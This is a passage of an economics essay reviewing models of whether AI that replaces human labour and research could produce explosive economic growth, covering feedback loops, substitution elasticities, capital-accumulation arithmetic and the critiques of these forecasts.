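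Borrowing the ratio assumes that AI will multiply the existing growth rate by about as much as steam, electricity and computers did, even if the causes differ. It also assumes that each technology caused the whole change in growth during its period. That is doubtful for computers, because poorer countries such as China were catching up with richer ones in the same decades, and in the United States computers brought less than ten years of faster productivity growth. The comparison also uses computers both as the model for the modest case and as one of the three revolutions behind the dramatic one.

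The ratio also depends on what the forecaster measures. Hanson gets a 60-fold increase in growth from industry by comparing the growth of world output in the twentieth century with its average over the whole farming era. Ye and colleagues get a 2.5-fold increase by comparing English productivity growth just before and after the change. They use Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of 5 percent a decade, which allows for the falling importance of land. Without that allowance, the estimate is 16 percent and the increase would be eightfold. Using 8 instead of 2.5 raises the average of the three ratios to 4.1, and the forecast for 2100 to more than 7 percent a year. The 2.5 figure leaves out the escape from scarce land, the part of the Industrial Revolution that AI would most resemble if it replaced human labour.

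## Growth models in which AI replaces human labour

Ye and colleagues estimated the size of the next acceleration from past ones. Other economists instead model the feedback that drove past accelerations, replace human workers with AI, and calculate the size from the model. These models are the best attempt to show that AI would speed up growth for the same reason as before.

### A loop that broke around 1880

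Davidson's argument that AI could restore the link from output to ideas has four steps.

1. For most of the last ten thousand years, higher output fed more people, and some of them had ideas that raised output again. Workers, tools and technology were all accumulable.
2. Together these three had increasing returns. An economy that doubled its workers and tools also got better technology from the extra people, so output could more than double and growth sped up.
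3. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as output rose. Output still bought machines and research, but it no longer brought more workers. Machines and technology alone didn't have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating.
4. If AI could replace people in both production and research, output would buy workers again, and growth should accelerate again.

The third step is the best historical evidence for the theory. The growth rate of income per person in the richest countries stopped rising at about the time the theory predicts and has stayed near 2 percent a year. But this is a single event, and much else changed in those decades.

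The theory also predicts slower growth if AI doesn't restore the loop. Growth has held steady because the number of researchers kept rising, and that number should rise more slowly as population growth falls. If research effort must grow by 3 percent a year for technology to improve by 1 percent a year, then research effort that grows by only 1 percent would improve technology by a third of a percent a year. Davidson therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century.

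### Returns to everything that output can buy

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth and estimated about an even chance of it by 2100. Their main argument restates Davidson's fourth step as a condition economists can check.

If K includes AI workers as well as machines, output is Y = A · K^α, where A is technology. Technology follows the idea production function, with research effort paid for out of output. Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its spending on research. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^α. The extra research eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/β), because λ/β measures how much technology improves for a given rise in effort. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2^(α + λ/β), and growth accelerates if

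α + λ/β > 1

Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at 0.32, so α has to exceed 0.68 for the sum of the two to exceed 1. If land and other fixed inputs have an exponent of 0.05, α is 0.95, and doubling the inputs that output can buy raises output 2.4-fold, which is more than enough to pay for the next doubling. Today output can buy machines but not workers, so α is only the exponent on machines, about 0.35. The sum is then 0.67, a doubling of machines raises output only 1.6-fold, and growth dies away unless the population grows.

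The same estimate of how hard ideas are to find fits both steady growth in the twentieth century and acceleration with AI. Erdil and Besiroglu add that, under this theory, long-run economic growth without AI shouldn't be much faster than the maximum rate of population growth, about 3 percent a year, which they find matches the historical record.

### How quickly capital pays for itself

The condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how soon. That depends largely on some simple accounting:

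growth of capital = share of output saved × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose that capital is worth three years of output, people save 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.25 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. If AI has replaced all labour and technology does not improve, output grows at the same rate as capital. The world economy already grows about that fast, so replacing every worker would not by itself accelerate growth.

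Growth of 30 percent a year requires 0.35 ÷ 0.25 = 1.4 units of output per unit of capital, more than four times the present third of a unit. More saving can't close the gap. Even if people saved everything they produced, growth would be only 28 percent. Several things could raise the ratio:

- **Better technology.** If it improves by 2 percent a year, the ratio reaches 1.4 after 72 years.
- **Longer hours.** A factory that now runs one shift a day could run three with AI workers.
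- **Cheaper equipment.** If the price of computers halves, a dollar spent on them buys twice as much work.
- **Cheap AI workers.** A company gets more output per dollar if a worker costs little compared with what it produces.

Short-lived equipment counteracts all of these. If capital were mostly chips that lose a quarter of their value each year, 30 percent growth would need a ratio of 2.2.

Trammell and Korinek conclude from their review that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. By this arithmetic, the first conclusion holds only if technology also keeps improving or AI workers are cheap.

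Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers could be very cheap. They start from an estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 in 2023. If AI software used that capacity as efficiently as a brain does, and each AI worker was as productive as the average American, growth would exceed 30 percent a year once people saved at least 20 percent of output. Because they ignore depreciation, this implies that each dollar of capital, including the AI workers, produces $1.50 of output a year.

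That high ratio depends on giving each AI worker very little other capital. On their figures, the average American worker uses about $424,000 of buildings and equipment. In their formula, investors seeking the best return would buy only about $6,400 of it for each AI worker, 66 times less, yet each worker would still produce more than a quarter as much as before. This may be realistic for an AI programmer, which needs little besides its chips, but not for an AI running a steel mill. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that forecasts of explosive growth apply economic models to conditions in which no one has tested them.

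### Growth from falling computer prices

In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, fast growth comes from cheaper equipment. Output depends on labour, with an exponent of 0.25, on ordinary computers, with 0.02, and on all other capital, with 0.5. Once machines can do any job, labour costs the same as computing, so labour's exponent moves to computers, which then have 0.27. The growth rate is

(technology growth + labour exponent × population growth + computer exponent × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − capital exponent − computer exponent)

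Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a rate of 34.7 percent.

before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3 percent

after: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ 0.23 = 45 percent

Nearly all of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If prices halved every ten years instead, growth after machines replaced human labour would be about 12 percent. If prices stopped falling, it would be 4.3 percent, the same as before the change. This agrees with the accumulation arithmetic, in which replacing labour makes growth fast only if the replacement keeps getting cheaper or better.

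Hanson also asked what would happen if customers insisted on human service in some jobs. If labour kept an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time would lengthen from 18 months to 27, and growth would still be about 31 percent a year.

In a more detailed version, computers take over jobs in order of difficulty. Wages rise while computers do few jobs, but can fall as fast as computer prices once computers do most jobs. The change can be quick. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a fairly hard job as in a fairly easy one, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year during the change, computers could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years. A long history of rising wages is therefore weak evidence that computers will never replace most workers.

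Hanson made some cautious assumptions. Doubling every input in his model less than doubles output, and faster growth doesn't speed up technology. But he also assumed an elasticity of substitution of one between jobs, which is generous because a large enough improvement in one job can then make up for a lack of progress in all the others.

### The slowest task

Charles Jones illustrates the opposite assumption with the space shuttle Challenger, an example that Conversable Economist repeats. The shuttle broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better engines or computers would not have saved it. Jones calls such parts weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he describes judgement as the weak link in research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert.

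Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a growth model in which AI is the latest stage of automation. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on tasks that machines can't do, such as child care. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth can then stay moderate even when automation is nearly complete, and tasks that machines can't do can limit research in the same way. But if AI fully automates both production and research, growth can become explosive in their model.

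Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show how much depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε. If tasks that now account for a share x of all costs became free and unlimited, output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − x))^(ε/(1−ε))

They apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and to half of all human work, which is about a third. The table also includes the case of all human work, about two-thirds of GDP. The last column shows what the accumulation arithmetic gives for each result, assuming 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation.

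| Elasticity between tasks | Free software | Half of labour free | All labour free | Growth once all labour is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 8% a year |
| 0.5 | 1.02-fold | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 20% a year |
| 0.75 | 1.06-fold | 3.4-fold | 27-fold | 220% a year |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and they cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. With values that low, even an unlimited supply of free workers would not bring growth of 30 percent unless technology also improved. These low values are a serious problem for Erdil and Besiroglu's cost calculation, which assumes an elasticity of one.

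However, economists estimate these elasticities from economies where workers are scarce. If workers became almost free, companies would redesign their products and buildings to use more labour and less equipment. Jones and Tonetti note that the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks once companies can move tasks from people to machines.

They also simulate growth over time, with AI automating research as well as production. In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and if every task can eventually be automated, income becomes infinite around 2060. If 3 percent of tasks can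 never be automated, growth ends up at about half a percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

These simulations rest on uncertain measurements, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when, a step they call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap could be as small as 0.1 points. Still, their main estimates suggest that without further automation after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If so, AI would continue the main cause of recent growth, whether or not it also shares a cause with the acceleration that farming brought.

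Critics mostly object to the pace of growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but expects at least 30 percent, believing that AI will automate tasks sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that a model meant to bridge the two sides produced surges in growth more easily than they expected.

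The weak-link argument is convincing if AI can do some jobs but not others, but it doesn't prove that some jobs will always need people. Jones and Tonetti don't claim it does, and they run simulations both with and without such jobs.

### Research in several industries at once

Most of these models treat research as a single activity, but AI may take over software research long before it can run a chip factory or a drug trial. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) therefore model several sectors, where discoveries in one help research in the others.

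One growth model in which AI replaces human labour has two feedbacks. The first is technological, because better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research. The second is economic, because higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

An example with mostly invented figures shows why small contributions matter. Suppose the size of the AI workforce depends on the efficiency of its software and the performance of its chips.

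1. Doubling the AI workforce leads to 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. By itself this loop dies away, because each round is smaller than the last.
2. AI also does 5 percent of the work in chip research, so a doubled AI workforce adds 0.05 doublings of research effort there. On the figures that Thorstad cites, chips improve by about five doublings for each doubling of effort, which gives 0.25 doublings of chip performance.
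3. The total is 1.05 doublings, so each round is larger than the last and progress accelerates.
4. If the larger AI workforce also raises output by 7 percent, and companies buy 7 percent more chips, that adds another 0.1 and brings the total to 1.15.

The researchers also ran a simulation, which they call simple, based on recent trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI already does all software research on its own, and that it does 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Under these assumptions, the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

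Infinite growth is impossible, so the six years are better read as a sign of how strong the feedback is than as a forecast. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances quickly enough. They agree with Jones and Tonetti that the outcome depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks, but the two teams simulate very different speeds.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each feedback loop alone would keep AI progress accelerating. The odds are about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. By these estimates, the loop most likely to sustain acceleration is also the one that most needs factories, power and money.

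### Knife edges and fading returns

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that forecasts of explosive growth follow almost automatically from the models' exponents. In the simplest model, with constant technology, growth fades if α is slightly below one, stays steady if exactly one, and explodes if slightly above one. Economists cannot measure α precisely enough to know which case applies.

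The objection is strongest against models that require an exponent of exactly one. Erdil and Besiroglu's model requires only a sum above one, and the sum is 1.27 when α is 0.95. As with self-improving software, a sum slightly above one has little effect for a long time. The table assumes that capital initially grows by 3.3 percent a year and that technology responds immediately to research spending.

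| α, with λ/β at 0.32 | Years until capital grows by 30 percent a year |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | Never |
| 0.70 | About 520 |
| 0.80 | About 86 |
| 0.95 | About 38 |

The last row shows that full automation alone need not bring explosive growth quickly. Growth takes off much faster only if AI workers are cheap or λ/β is higher.

In some models, a small change in the role of human labour can change growth abruptly. In one version of Hanson's model, computers get cheaper as people gain experience in making them. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model no longer produces steady growth. A forecast that changes this much when AI takes over 4 percent of human work is unreliable.

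The essay also predicts that λ/β will fall from 0.32 toward zero without a major breakthrough. If α is 0.95, growth keeps accelerating until the ratio falls to 0.05, but much more slowly as the ratio nears that value. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a specific reason the ratio could fall. Standard models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion. But a battery company that spends a year testing a thousand designs at once can't use the results to design the next thousand until the year is over. Epoch AI thinks automated research would probably still produce an explosion, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

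The essay's other objections concern scale and demand. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but people eventually want hamburgers, and only some ideas about pizza help to make them. AI workers could switch to making hamburgers, so this alone doesn't stop growth, but returns measured in one industry are a poor guide to the whole economy. Demand is a harder problem because, at 30 percent growth a year, output rises almost 14-fold in ten years. Even if people save a quarter of that output throughout, they have to want almost 14 times as much consumption as before. The essay predicts that AI will bring a dramatic but temporary speed-up.

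Building also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu report that investment delays of a few years only slightly reduce growth in their model, but the arithmetic of capital accumulation suggests a larger effect. If every new factory, power station and data centre took three years to start producing, an economy that would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year would grow by about 16 percent, still far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

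### How much of the models comes from history

Both the models' feedback loop, in which more output leads to more workers and so to more ideas, and their estimate of λ/β come from history. With that estimate, as in Kremer's model, the loop is too weak to have sped up growth in pre-industrial England, where land's exponent was 0.54 and α and λ/β summed to 0.78.

By 1860 land's exponent had fallen to 0.29, and the sum was 1.03. On these figures, England's feedback loop became just strong enough to accelerate growth by itself only a couple of decades before falling birth rates ended it.

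If ideas used to be easier to find, the loop could have been stronger in the past. But in that case λ/β has already fallen a long way and might keep falling, as the Foundation for American Innovation expects. Erdil and Besiroglu also give some weight to institutional explanations, which they say should lower confidence that more workers alone would bring explosive growth.

The AI version of the loop could be strong even if the historical one was weak, because land now matters much less. It would also be faster, since companies can build computers in months. But a forecast that depends on these differences from the past gets little support from the historical precedent.

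The rest of the forecast depends on the assumptions that AI can do nearly all tasks in production and research, that it is cheap compared with what it produces, and that no other scarce input replaces labour as the limit on growth. Economists can measure the quantities that would show whether these assumptions hold.

| Quantity | Recent estimate | What explosive growth would need |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output per unit of capital | About 0.33 | 1.4, with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation |
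| λ/β for the whole economy | 0.32 | Above 0.05, if α is 0.95, and much higher for a quick takeoff |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 to 0.5 | Above about 0.57, if free labour is to be enough without better technology |
| Labour's share of income | About two-thirds | A fall to a small fraction, as AI takes over the tasks people are paid for |

Output per unit of capital would probably be the most useful of these to watch, because statistical agencies already publish figures for both output and capital. It also reflects much of the disagreement, since cheap AI workers would raise it, while tasks that still need people, expensive power stations and short-lived chips would hold it down. If it doubled from 0.33 to 0.67, capital would grow by about 12 percent a year instead of 3.3 percent.
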